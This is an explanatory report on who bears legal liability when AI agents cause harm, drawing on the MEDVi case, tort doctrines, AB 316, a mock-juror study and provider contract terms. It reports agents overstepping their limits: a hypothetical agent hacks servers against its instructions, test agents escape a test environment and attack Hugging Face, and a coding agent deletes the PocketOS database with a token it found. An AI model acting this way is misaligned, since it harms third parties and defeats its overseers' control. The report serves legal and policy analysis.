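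MEDVi replied that it had never received a letter from the FDA, that the website, medvi.io, belonged to an affiliate whose text was out of date, and that its own site was medvi.org. Harrison Dupré gives several reasons to doubt this in *AI-Powered Drug Marketer Medvi Responds After Allegations About Fake Doctors and Patients*. The FDA addressed the letter to MEDVi, LLC. When her publication, Futurism, first reported on medvi.io, the site carried no notice that an affiliate ran it, and it told customers to write to a medvi.org address. In December 2025, when the FDA reviewed medvi.io, the medvi.org homepage showed the same MEDVi-branded bottles that the FDA objected to. Harrison Dupré asked when medvi.io had passed to an affiliate and who the affiliate was, but MEDVi did not answer.

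Even if MEDVi's account is right, the company failed at compliance. A company that pays outsiders to sell under its name needs somebody to check what they publish. At a larger firm, that person would have had a record of who controlled medvi.io and when, which would make the dispute easy to settle.

### The lawsuit that left MEDVi out

In November 2025 Darby Day, a customer from North Carolina, sued over weight-loss pills he had bought through MEDVi for $279.99. His *Class Action Complaint* (2025) alleges that the pills, an oral version of the injectable drug tirzepatide, could not work because the body cannot absorb the drug in that form. Day sued OpenLoop and the pharmacy Triad Rx but not MEDVi, which his lawyers describe as one of dozens of nearly identical storefronts with OpenLoop "at the hub".

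OpenLoop and Triad Rx have asked the court to dismiss the case. They argue that compounding is legal, that no law requires FDA approval for compounded oral tirzepatide, and that Day has not alleged an injury that would let him sue under the federal racketeering law, according to Fierce Healthcare's *White-label telehealth provider, pharmacy sued over 'snake oil' compounded oral GLP-1*. The same lawyers later brought a similar case in Pennsylvania, *Freeland v. Foothills Pharmacy* (2026), which also names a pharmacy.

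Day's lawyers do not explain in the complaint why MEDVi is not a defendant, but they mention two likely reasons. They could find the address of MEDVi's registered agent but no public information about who owned or managed the company. They also note that MEDVi had failed to appear in an earlier telemarketing lawsuit after receiving the court papers. OpenLoop had a known chief executive and a headquarters, and a case against it could cover pills sold through every storefront. Here a small firm's obscurity helped concentrate legal pressure on its supplier. A later section covers when the law holds such a supplier responsible for its customers' conduct.

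MEDVi has still been sued over spam from affiliates. Buntz describes a class action, filed in California in March 2026, that seeks $1,000 per email on behalf of at least 100,000 people. At one email each, that would come to $100 million, more than MEDVi's entire profit for 2025. Regulators can also pursue the people behind a small company. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer-protection law, obtained an order against the weight-loss telehealth company NextMed that also binds its principals.

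The MEDVi case shows how AI can help a business scale, not how an agent can cause harm on its own. People decided to sell these drugs and to pay affiliates, and affiliate spam and fake testimonials are much older than AI. AI lowered the cost of producing the website, the faces and the advertisements. The customer-service chatbot came closest to acting independently. It sometimes offered hair-loss drugs that MEDVi didn't sell or invented prices, which Gallagher honoured.

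The fixed cost of compliance doesn't explain the problems either. A compliance officer paid $150,000 would have cost MEDVi about 0.2% of its 2025 profit, though a freelance bookkeeper with $60,000 in sales couldn't afford one. Before AI agents, a company could hardly grow to MEDVi's size without hiring people who might object to what it was doing. Agents removed the need to hire those people, which also removed that check.

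### Whether larger firms behave better

Compliance departments do not guarantee compliance. In July 2026 the FTC sued Hims & Hers, alleging that it had illegally shared patients' health data with advertisers and misled its customers (Hughes, 2026, *FTC sues Hims & Hers over alleged privacy violations, deceptive billing practices*). The company called the claims baseless. Whatever the outcome, its staff of more than two thousand did not prevent the dispute.

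Violation rates are hard to compare by firm size because regulators don't inspect firms at random and small firms may attract fewer complaints. Surveys of workers avoid part of this problem. *Broken Laws, Unprotected Workers* (Bernhardt et al., 2009) reports a survey of 4,387 low-wage workers in Chicago, Los Angeles and New York. Those at companies with fewer than 100 employees were more likely to have suffered violations of employment law, such as pay below the minimum wage, though violations were common at larger companies too. This suggests that small firms comply less, at least with wage law. But the small employers in the survey were businesses such as restaurants and laundries, and a two-person software company may behave differently.

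### Compliance as a rented service

The best counterargument is that agents also make compliance cheap. The FDA publishes its warning letters, and those from February 2026 quote the offending phrases. An agent could read every letter, compare each new advertisement with them, hold back anything similar and log the decision. It would cost far less than a compliance officer and could check all 5,000 advertisements, where a human reviewer might only check a sample. Honest owners who have never heard of the rule would benefit most.

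Sellers of such tools may promise more than they deliver. In 2024 the FTC brought a case against DoNotPay, which advertised "the world's first robot lawyer". DoNotPay offered to check a small business's website for hundreds of violations of federal and state law, using only the customer's email address. The FTC alleged that the check did not work, and that the company had never tested whether its chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000. Its product was much weaker than current models, so the case is weak evidence of what automated compliance could achieve now. But it does show that a buyer with no legal training can't easily tell a good check from a worthless one.

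Gallagher's own choices support the same conclusion, with the same caveat about older tools. The Star reports that as MEDVi grew, he replaced AI accounting software with an accounting firm and an online legal service with a law firm.

A tool that detects violations also helps only if the owner wants to stop them. MEDVi's website carried a notice that people in its advertisements "may be actors or AI portraying doctors", so somebody there had recognised the problem and responded with a disclaimer. Software might well have drafted the same notice. An owner can simply change an agent's instructions. A human compliance officer depends on the owner for a salary and may also give in, but can refuse to sign, resign, or take copies of documents to a regulator.

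Small firms can rent people as well as software, and there is more evidence about renting people. According to Fierce Healthcare, OpenLoop's chief executive says the company supports over 170 organisations, so it can spread the cost of doctors, licences and legal forms across all of them. According to Day's complaint, one storefront, Agile Telehealth, used a patient consent form with OpenLoop's name in the header, and another, Diddly Health, had terms of use that matched OpenLoop's in nearly everything but the company names. If OpenLoop's lawyers draft a form well, every storefront that copies it benefits, even if the owner has never read it.

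Mistakes spread in the same way. Buntz reports that an intruder broke into OpenLoop's systems in January 2026 and claimed to have taken the records of about 1.6 million patients. OpenLoop confirmed that at least 68,160 people were affected in Texas alone. In April, Axios reported that the company faced two active lawsuits. Its co-defendant Triad Rx had received an FDA warning about "serious deficiencies" related to sterilisation. A storefront that pays a supplier to handle compliance has to judge whether the supplier is any good, and a two-person firm is poorly placed to do that.

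The service may also not cover the riskiest part of the business. CareValidate and OpenLoop handled compliance for MEDVi, but the FDA's complaints were about marketing, which Gallagher had kept and handled with his AI tools and agencies. How the contracts divided this work isn't public. The FDA holds the storefront responsible for compliance even if it hires others to do the work. In June 2026 it told another seller, FITISH, to put appropriate resources into correcting its violations and preventing new ones, and reminded the firm that complying with federal law was its own responsibility.

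## How courts and statutes divide blame for an agent's acts

The FDA could hold a storefront responsible without asking who wrote its software, because the rules on drug marketing apply to whoever sells the drug. Getting compensation for harm is harder. Suppose the two-person concierge business from earlier sends its agent on an errand for a client, and the agent deletes a medical clinic's appointment list, which costs the clinic $100,000. The clinic has no contract with the client, the concierge business, the agent provider or the model provider, so it has to rely on tort law, which covers civil wrongs between people who may never have dealt with each other.

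| Route | What the clinic must prove | Whom it could reach |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | A duty of care, a lack of reasonable care, and a foreseeable kind of loss that resulted | The concierge business most easily; the client if the instruction was careless; the agent and model providers if a court accepts that they owe strangers a duty |
| Vicarious liability, if courts extended it to AI | That the agent did something that would be a civil wrong if an employee had done it | The concierge business, as the "employer" |
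| Product liability | A defect that caused a kind of damage the law covers | The agent provider, and perhaps the model provider as maker of a component |

### Negligence

A negligence claim can reach the most defendants, but it requires the most proof. *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), from Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, shows where such a claim might fail. IMDA convened more than 20 members of the country's legal community, who worked through a case much like the gym booking. Alice asks a personal-assistant agent to sign her up for a popular class that opens at midnight. The cloud company that stores her details is down for maintenance, so the agent hacks its servers. The hack causes more downtime and exposes other customers' files, and some of those customers lose money to identity theft. Alice had told the agent to ask before doing anything sensitive. In its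 written reasoning, the agent noted her instruction, and also that she was asleep and the class might soon be full.

The group was unsure whether the company that supplied Alice's agent owed those customers any duty. Singapore's courts look for a close and direct relationship between the parties, and a duty to everyone whose files an agent might expose would be almost a duty to the whole world. One reply was that companies sell agents for use at scale, and people already expect these companies to patch security flaws. California starts from a broader rule, which its Senate Judiciary Committee summarises as making everyone responsible for injuries that result from their lack of ordinary care. But the clinic could face a different obstacle there, because American courts, like English ones, are often reluctant to make a careless person pay for a stranger's purely financial loss.

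What counts as reasonable care depends on what each party controls. According to the group, a model developer can train the model to follow instructions, add guardrails against illegal acts and disclose known weaknesses. The company that builds the agent can test whether it follows instructions and give users a way to approve its actions. Alice can write cautious instructions and monitor the agent, though watching it constantly would be a large burden. The group suggested judging her as a "reasonable non-technical user". A court would probably expect more from the concierge business, which runs an agent for hundreds of paying clients. That makes it the easiest defendant to beat in a negligence claim, though it is also the least likely to have any money.

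Courts generally ask whether the type of harm was foreseeable and ignore the exact manner in which it came about, so defendants who object that nobody could have foreseen what the agent did may gain less than they hope. In IMDA's example, a trading agent steals from other users' accounts. The company that deployed it might not have foreseen theft, but it could have foreseen that the agent would cause financial losses. Some members argued that because agents are known to be unpredictable, everyone who builds or uses one has accepted the risk. According to the paper, this is probably not enough, since a court still needs a defined type of harm, and hacking a cloud company arguably goes far beyond booking a class. The clinic's case looks easier, because losing some bookings is an obvious risk of letting an agent change them.

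Proving fault may be the bigger problem, because the deletion could have resulted from the model's training, the agent's design, the client's wording or some combination, and the companies hold most of the evidence. The agent's written reasoning helps, but it may not accurately describe what led to the act. Anat Lior, the Drexel University law professor, told Axios that courts can sometimes avoid this inquiry. If a self-driving car runs a red light, a court may infer fault from the event alone. That works well when one company is responsible for the whole car. With an agent, the event would show that something had gone wrong, but not which of several companies had been careless.

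The IMDA group accepted that the agent might do the damage even if everyone in the chain took reasonable care. Under negligence law, the clinic would then bear its own loss.

### Treating the agent like an employee

An employer is liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer chose, trained and supervised them well. If a human assistant at the concierge business had carelessly deleted the list, the clinic would only need to prove that the assistant was careless.

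Vicarious liability normally requires a wrong by another legal person, which an AI agent is not. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of senior lawyers and judges whose statements on English law are influential but not binding, published a draft statement on AI harms in January 2026 and the final version in July. In the draft, the taskforce reasoned that nobody can be vicariously liable for AI because it has no legal personality. An employer can still be liable for an employee who uses AI carelessly.

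There is a policy argument for extending the rule anyway. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) points out that if a company is liable for a clerk's mistakes but not for those of an agent doing the same job, it has a reason to replace the clerk. Employers generally can't escape liability by saying that an employee made an independent decision, and on this view the same excuse shouldn't work for software.

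That would close a gap for large companies. It would do little in the clinic's case, because it would add to the liability of the one business that can't pay, but not to that of the companies behind it. A court could in theory treat the model provider as the employer, since the provider trained the model much as an employer trains staff. But the provider didn't assign the errand and had no say in how the concierge business ran.

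### Product liability

Under strict liability, a manufacturer can be liable for a defective product however careful it was. This would let the clinic sue the companies that made the agent instead of the concierge business, without having to reconstruct those companies' decisions. The clinic would still have to show a defect, and deleting other people's records without asking could well count as one.

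The classic argument for strict liability comes from *Escola*, a 1944 California case in which Justice Roger Traynor wrote that a manufacturer can insure against injuries and spread the cost across its customers. Nguyen and colleagues think this reasoning fits most companies that train and deploy AI, but note that no American jurisdiction has enacted strict liability for AI products. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose it on AI makers under current law, at least if they see AI as socially useful. Without strict liability, victims would have to show that a company was negligent in how it tested, released, monitored or safeguarded its model, which is difficult while norms about reasonable safety practice are still forming. Calo does think negligence law can push companies towards better controls, as it has in computer security.

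Lior's view that frontier laboratories are often best placed to bear primary responsibility doesn't depend on strict liability. Laboratories can fix a model for every customer at once, which is a reason to expect more care from them even under negligence law. The main objection, that a laboratory knows little about how each customer will use the model, is stronger for some harms than for others. For example, a laboratory can train a model to ask before deleting anything that belongs to a stranger, even without knowing which lists matter to a particular clinic.

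The Trump administration says it wants AI makers to be liable. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that this was the best way to guarantee safety, according to *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026). If Calo is right, current law makes AI makers liable for less than Bessent's remark suggests. Two proposals in Congress would expand their liability. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking abilities. A draft from Representative Lori Trahan would go further, making developers liable for harm even if they had taken reasonable care.

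### Rules against "the AI did it"

Some lawmakers, judges and regulators have meanwhile addressed the narrower problem that a company might blame its own software. California's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, better known by its bill number, AB 316, applies to defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff. They may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The wording is broad enough to cover everyone from the model provider to the user. AB 316 took effect on 1 January 2026, and the law firm Baker Botts calls its prohibition "narrow but targeted".

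AB 316 is narrow. It creates no new duty, and it expressly lets defendants present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people. In the clinic's case, the model provider couldn't argue that the agent decided on its own to delete the list, but it could argue that the concierge business had switched off the approval step. AB 316 therefore stops defendants from blaming the agent but leaves them free to blame one another, and a provider with good lawyers will probably win that argument against a two-person business.

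AB 316 also removes only a defence, so it can't help a victim whose claim lacks a required element. The main American hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires intentional access to a computer. Andrew asked for a better place on a waitlist, and probably didn't intend the agent to cancel anybody's booking. In Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC*, the Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm argues that agents' actions are not independent of their creators, but that hacking law is poorly equipped to attach liability to them. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, told Bloomberg that agents could do things that would be crimes if a human did them, "and yet no one could be liable under current law", according to Stanciuc's summary.

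Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, rejects the idea that agents create a special puzzle. At an event on 25 September 2026, he argued that talking about agents as if they were people helps shield companies from liability. When somebody tells a tool to do something and the tool does it, he said, nobody asks "what do we do about the tool?" His argument is persuasive when the agent follows instructions, but the cases are harder when it does something nobody told it to do.

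His position also applies more clearly to the company running an agent than to the company that made it. In 2024 Ferguson dissented when the FTC penalised Rytr, whose writing tool could generate fake reviews. He thought it wrong to punish a developer because other people might misuse a general-purpose product. In 2025, under his leadership, the FTC withdrew the order. A speech doesn't bind a court either. Still, Zweifel-Keegan reads Ferguson's emphasis on audit trails as a practical warning that companies will need logs of who authorised a task and with what limits.

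A German court has gone further and treated AI output as Google's own statement. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, had falsely linked two Munich publishers to subscription traps and fraud. German law normally treats a search engine as an indirect participant, liable for other people's content only after someone notifies it of an obvious violation. In a judgment dated 28 May 2026, the Munich Regional Court held Google directly liable. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, explains that the court saw the overview as a new text because it contained claims found in none of the cited pages, and that Google had introduced and controlled the system that produced it.

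Google had replied that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. Connor (2026) reports in *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* that the judges disagreed because the overview read as a complete answer and gave no hint that it might be unreliable. According to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich*, the judges also reasoned in their written judgment that if the law treated overviews like ordinary search results, people harmed by AI-generated falsehoods would have no legal remedy.

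Vetrugno concludes that a company is now responsible for the output of any generative system it puts between itself and the public, but that seems too broad for now. The ruling granted an injunction, backed by fines of up to €250,000 per violation, but awarded no damages, and Google said it would appeal. Google built the model, designed the product and published the answers, so the court didn't have to divide responsibility among separate companies. Courts in Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm have reasoned similarly, and the Hamm case can go to Germany's Federal Court of Justice. Under the same reasoning, a rented chatbot's false statements on a concierge business's website might well count as the business's own.

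### Dividing a $100,000 loss

Suppose the clinic overcomes all these obstacles. The court puts 10% of the fault on the model provider, 70% on the concierge business as deployer, and 20% on the client who gave the agent its task. Only the provider can pay. (In a one-person firm, the owner would carry both of the last two shares, or 90%.)

Under several liability, each party pays only its own share, so the clinic collects $10,000 and loses the other $90,000. Under joint and several liability, the clinic may collect the whole loss from any one liable party, so it gets $100,000 from the provider. The provider can then claim $70,000 from the concierge business and $20,000 from the client, but those claims are worthless if neither has money. The rule therefore determines whether the clinic or the provider bears the loss when the other defendants can't pay.

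Many American states use something in between. Some apply joint and several liability only to a defendant whose share of the fault exceeds a threshold, often about half. Others divide the shares that nobody can collect among the remaining parties in proportion to their fault. A victim who is partly to blame, as the clinic might be if it kept no backup of its list, may have to absorb some of those shares too.

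| Rule | Clinic blameless (provider 10%, deployer 70%, user 20%) | Clinic 10% at fault (provider 10%, deployer 60%, user 20%) |
|---|---|---|
| Several liability | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Joint and several liability | $100,000 | $90,000 |
| Joint and several liability above 50% fault only | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Uncollectible shares reallocated in proportion to fault | $100,000 | $50,000 |

In the reallocation example, the clinic and the provider are equally at fault, so they split the $80,000 that the others can't pay. In a state that still follows contributory negligence, a clinic with even 1% of the fault would get nothing.

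Joint and several liability also changes what the lawyers fight about. The provider gains little by reducing its share of the blame from 10% to 5%, since it would still owe the full damages, so it needs to get its share down to zero. Under several liability, every percentage point is worth $1,000, so the provider has a steady incentive to push blame towards people who can't pay.

The employee analogy matters more where liability depends on a threshold share of fault. Nguyen and colleagues cite *Spencer v. Johnson*, a Pennsylvania case in which the jury put 45% of the fault on an employer and 19% on its employee. The court added the two shares because an employer must answer for its employee's entire share. The 64% total exceeded Pennsylvania's 60% threshold and made the employer jointly and severally liable. If courts treated agents like employees, they could add an agent's share of the blame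 to the deployer's in the same way.

Colorado uses relative fault for discrimination claims over important decisions that an automated system materially influenced. Its 2026 law replacing the state's earlier AI Act divides fault between developers and deployers according to their contributions. If a small employer's screening software unlawfully rejected an applicant and the employer became insolvent, the applicant would presumably collect only the developer's share. The law wouldn't affect the clinic's claim, which doesn't involve discrimination.

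The EU has taken nearly the opposite approach. Its new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product and imposes strict liability for defects. When two or more companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can recover the full amount from any of them. The directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. But it works through national laws, and if a country is late in passing one, a victim there generally can't use the directive itself against a private company. Only individuals can claim, and only for personal injury, damage to property, or the loss of data that they don't use professionally. The clinic therefore couldn't claim for its appointment list, though a patient who became seriously ill after missing an appointment might have a claim.

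England has no special rule for agents, and the Taskforce's approach leaves most claims to ordinary negligence law. That law already helps victims by letting them recover the whole of an indivisible loss from any one of the people who negligently caused it. The clinic would still have to prove that the provider had been negligent, but it could then collect $100,000 from the provider even if the provider bore only 10% of the blame.

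Singapore hasn't settled on a rule. Most of the IMDA group thought existing common law could handle many cases, but warned that consumers would struggle to prove their claims. Singapore's product-liability rules are narrow and don't cover losses from AI. Some members saw an analogy with *Rylands v Fletcher*, the nineteenth-century English case that makes landowners strictly liable when something dangerous escapes from their land. Others were wary of calling agents dangerous in that sense. They worried that strict liability would expose companies to open-ended claims, treat careful developers the same as careless ones and make users less cautious. The paper's possible compromises include limiting strict liability to high-risk uses, capping damages, and making one solvent company pay first and recover from the others later.

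That last option comes closest to solving the clinic's problem. It would also make the solvent company an unwilling insurer of every small business that uses its model. Providers can try to recover the cost through their contracts, but they can't collect from a business that has no money.

### What mock jurors did with the blame

Juries set percentages like these in many American trials, and AB 316 can't stop jurors from privately blaming the AI. Nguyen and colleagues tested how often they might do so. Their 199 American participants each judged two of four stories. In one, a scammer used a cloned voice to fake a kidnapping. In another, someone passed an AI-written weight-loss plan to a friend with kidney problems. In the third, an editor gave an author's unpublished manuscript to an AI system, which leaked it. In the fourth, which was close to the clinic's case, an AI system deleted files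 from a shared server whose manager had ignored two emails recommending backups.

In the first of the experiment's three phases, participants divided the fault among the victim, the user, the AI system and the company offering it. (Nguyen and colleagues call this company the "deployer", but in these stories it is closer to an agent provider or model provider, and the user is closer to a small business.) The researchers then told participants that an AI system isn't a legal person and can't bear fault, and asked them to divide the blame again. In the final phase, participants learned rules such as joint and several liability and repeated the task while a calculator showed what their percentages would mean in dollars.

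Of the 190 participants who passed the attention checks on both stories, 69 (36%) assigned some of the fault to the AI itself in at least one story. This was most common in the stories about the leaked manuscript and the deleted files, where nearly 40% of answers did so. One participant assigned the AI 65% of the fault for deleting the files without checking with anyone. The participant saw no reason to blame the company separately because it "wasn't directly involved in the deletion", which is almost exactly the argument that AB 316 forbids defendants to make.

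Once the AI was no longer an option, the user, the victim or both received a larger share of the blame in 71 of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI (73%). The share rose for the user alone in 31 answers, for the victim alone in 23, and for both in 17. But this measure assumes that the company should absorb all of the AI's blame, so it would also count a participant who scaled up everyone's share in proportion to bring the total back to 100%. When Nguyen and colleagues allowed for this, the victim or user still gained more than a proportional share in 26 of 95 answers (27%).

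A few percentage points of fault can change what a company owes by thousands of dollars. In the manuscript story, three participants started by assigning 10% of the blame to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. One later moved the AI's 15 points to the company, another spread them proportionally among the other three parties, and the third shifted blame towards the victim and the user. If the loss were $100,000, the user had no money and several liability applied, the company would pay $55,000 under the first division, $47,000 under the second and $30,000 under the third.

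Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability for companies and users who deploy or use generative AI without reasonable care. This would protect a victim when blame shifts to a user who can't pay, but not when it shifts to the victim, whose own share is still deducted from the award.

In the final phase, the researchers found little sign that joint and several liability leads jurors to invent some fault for a rich company so that the victim is paid, which is a common worry about the rule. No single rule produced a statistically significant shift in the victim's favour, and the pooled effect was about four percentage points. However, the researchers tested joint and several liability only on the kidnapping and weight-loss stories, in which, by design, the company did not contribute to the harm. Most participants had already given the company no fault. A provider's role in an agent's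 mistake will often be more ambiguous, and jurors may then be easier to sway. Participants also weren't told who could pay, whereas a real juror can guess that OpenAI has more money than a sole trader.

The study's design has other weaknesses. Participants read short descriptions online and decided alone, whereas real jurors hear witnesses and lawyers and have to persuade one another. The second phase had no comparison group that answered again with the AI still an option, so some of the change in answers could be second thoughts or noise. Because the stories treat the developer and the company offering the AI as one defendant, the study also can't show how jurors would divide fault between a model provider and the two-person firm that rents its model.

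### When the model provider runs the agents

California's lawsuit against OpenAI avoids that division. In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models got out of a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. OpenAI had developed the models and was running the agents itself in a cybersecurity evaluation. It was therefore model provider, agent provider, deployer and user at once, and it has the money to pay damages.

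California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI deliberately removed or left out safeguards while testing models it knew to be dangerous, and missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had already escaped. It says OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it days later. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint also alleges that OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 incidents of lost control to investigators but publicly disclosed only 27.

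No court has yet ruled on these allegations. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the lawsuit appears to single out the company over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The company says it has since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports. If every laboratory has the problem, OpenAI may not have been unusually careless, but it would also find it harder to claim surprise.

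The state is suing under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and for public nuisance, which concerns interference with rights that a community shares. Because it isn't suing for negligence, it doesn't have to prove that OpenAI owed Hugging Face a duty of care. It wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. It also seeks restitution and a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by both, the penalties would total $400,000, a small sum for OpenAI. They could be far larger if the court counted a violation for every customer who saw a misleading statement about safety. The court orders would probably matter more than the penalties, and none of these remedies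 would directly compensate Hugging Face for the break-in.

Much of the case depends on OpenAI having run the agents itself. In its complaint, California accepts that OpenAI puts safeguards on the models it releases, but criticizes the company for leaving them off during its own experiments. If a two-person firm had rented a released model and its agents had done the same damage, California would instead have to show that OpenAI's safeguards on the released model were inadequate, or that OpenAI should have noticed what its customer's agents were doing.

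## What provider contracts shift onto users

A two-person firm must accept the provider's terms before it can rent a released model. Those terms can determine which of the two companies ultimately pays for harm, and they mostly make it the customer, though they can't determine what either company owes a third party such as the clinic. They also let the provider end the customer's access, sometimes without notice. Providers therefore use the same contracts to shift responsibility to small firms and to keep much of the control themselves.

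### Who answers for the agent

OpenAI addresses agents most directly. Its *Service terms* (2026), last updated on 13 November, make users "responsible for actions" taken by its agents, which it calls dots. Users must also set suitable limits, review what the agent does and monitor their accounts, and they are responsible for anything it buys. ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' terms, dates these duties to 30 September 2026.

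Anthropic adopted similar wording earlier. Its *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), effective 8 October 2025, make individuals responsible for "all Actions", meaning whatever Claude does for them with software, data or other systems. Its *Commercial Terms of Service*, which ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Commercial Terms* dates to 17 June 2025, make businesses responsible for all activity under their accounts and require them to judge when a human should review the output. If Andrew ran his gym-booking agent through his own Anthropic account, he had accepted responsibility for what it did, including the cancelled reservation, before he started using it, at least as far as Anthropic was concerned.

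Anysphere, which makes the coding agent Cursor (recently renamed Grok Build), has a narrower clause. It covers the riskiest setting, in which the agent runs code without anyone approving it. The clause appears in both the *Terms of Service*, for people who sign up online, and the *Master Services Agreement*, for business customers. Under it, anyone who turns this setting on assumes "all risks", including outages and lost data, and must supply their own safeguards, testing and monitoring.

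These clauses have a reasonable justification, because the user knows best what the agent can reach and how much damage it could do there. OpenAI asks only for oversight "appropriate to the task", which is close to what a court would expect in a negligence case. But people buy agents so that they don't have to watch every step, and Anysphere disclaims the risks of a mode it sells.

Providers also promise little about how well an agent will work. OpenAI, Anthropic and Anysphere all supply their services "as is", though OpenAI and Anysphere promise business customers that the product will broadly match its documentation. If the documentation said that the agent always asks before deleting a database, and it didn't ask, a business customer might have a claim. Even this promise seems unusual. According to March 2025 figures from TermScout and Stanford's CodeX centre, cited by the website State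 of AI, 17% of AI contracts included such a warranty and 88% of vendors capped their own liability. The website gets one of Anthropic's caps wrong, so its figures need some caution.

### Caps and indemnities

A liability cap limits what the provider has to pay its own customer. An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's losses or legal claims, so it affects who pays when someone outside the contract sues.

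OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) cover individuals, and a separate Services Agreement covers businesses. The business clauses in the table come from the version OpenAI published in May 2025. The current version, effective 1 January 2026, has the same cap and also requires arbitration, according to ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms*. Anysphere's terms for online customers had the same text in September and October 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Cursor Terms of Service*.

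| Contract | Most the provider will owe the customer | Claims against the provider that the customer must cover | Where disputes go |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, individuals (January 2026) | 12 months' fees or $100, whichever is greater | Claims related to its use, but only if the customer is a business or organisation | Arbitration, with 30 days to opt out |
| OpenAI, business (May 2025) | 12 months' fees | Claims about products the customer builds, its inputs and outputs, or use that breaks the agreement | Arbitration |
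| Anthropic, individuals (October 2025) | 6 months' fees or $100, whichever is greater | Claims related to almost any use | San Francisco courts |
| Anthropic, business (June 2025) | 12 months' fees | Claims about the customer's inputs, or use that breaks certain rules | Arbitration |
| Anysphere, online sign-up (October 2026) | 6 months' fees or $100, whichever is greater | Claims about misuse, breaches of the terms or the law, or inputs that violate others' rights | Texas courts |
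| Anysphere, business (undated) | 12 months' fees | Claims that the customer's data infringes intellectual property, or about use that breaks the agreement | Texas courts |

A firm that pays Anthropic $200 a month could therefore recover at most $1,200 or $2,400, depending on which contract covers the product it buys. Anthropic applies its consumer terms to Claude Pro even when a business uses it, so an owner who runs a company on a cheap individual plan gets the lower cap.

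In their contracts with business customers, OpenAI and Anysphere lift the cap on liability if either side is grossly negligent. Anysphere also lifts the cap for the customer alone if the customer breaks its use restrictions, which include a ban on sending Anysphere health or payment-card data that has special legal protection. A small firm that carelessly let its agent read customers' card details could owe Anysphere an unlimited amount, while Anysphere's liability for ordinary carelessness would stay capped.

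Indemnities matter more in the clinic's case. Suppose the concierge business had built its agent on OpenAI's API, which lets other software use its models. Under the May 2025 agreement, the business must cover claims against OpenAI related to products it builds with the API, and the cap doesn't apply. In the earlier example, a provider that paid the clinic's whole $100,000 loss could ordinarily reclaim $70,000 from the concierge business, but the indemnity would let it demand all $100,000. Many American courts won't read a general indemnity as covering a company's own negligence, so OpenAI might lose some or all of that claim.

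The indemnity could shift nearly the whole loss to a large company but not to a business with no money, so the contracts protect a provider best when its customer can pay.

ConductAtlas' *User Indemnification Obligation* counts this kind of clause on 71 of the 325 platforms it tracks, and Google also requires business users to defend and indemnify it.

In return, providers protect their customers mainly against intellectual property claims. OpenAI, Anthropic and Anysphere will defend a business customer against claims that the AI's output infringes intellectual property. According to JD Supra's *Anthropic Joins the Party, Offers Copyright Shield to Enterprise AI Customers*, Google, Microsoft and several others were offering similar protection by the end of 2023, though generally not to people using free versions. The exceptions are broad. OpenAI's protection lapses if the customer ignored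 a relevant safety feature or combined the output with another company's product, which agents routinely do. None of these indemnities would cover a deleted appointment list or a hacked server.

Copyright risk was presumably easier for providers to accept because much of it came from their own training data, and because large customers were nervous about buying without protection. If so, providers might also accept some of the risk from agents' actions once enough large customers insist on it. Companies that build agents could do this before model providers do. Loyal Agents, a project that compares AI companies' terms, notes that an agent provider can accept limited duties to its customers even when its model provider accepts none.

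### The PocketOS deletion

In April 2026 PocketOS, a small company that sells reservation, payment and vehicle-tracking software to car-rental businesses, suffered the kind of loss these clauses deal with. Its founder, Jer Crane, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that a Cursor agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had deleted the live production database and the backups stored beside it at Railway, a cloud company, with one command in nine seconds. Crane wrote that some of the rental businesses "literally cannot operate their businesses without us".

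The agent had run into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting the storage volume that held the data, according to The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds”*. It used an access token it had found, which PocketOS hadn't realised would allow the deletion. The Verge recommends some scepticism because part of the story comes from the chatbot's own explanation. That makes the account of the agent's reasoning doubtful, but the report of the deletion doesn't depend on that explanation.

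Crane blamed "systemic failures" at two vendors, Cursor and Railway. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* adds that PocketOS ran the agent on live infrastructure when it could have used a test environment. Both criticisms seem fair. Railway's system accepted a destructive command from a token with broader permissions than its owner knew about, and the agent used that token without asking. But PocketOS had kept its recent backups on the same volume as the data.

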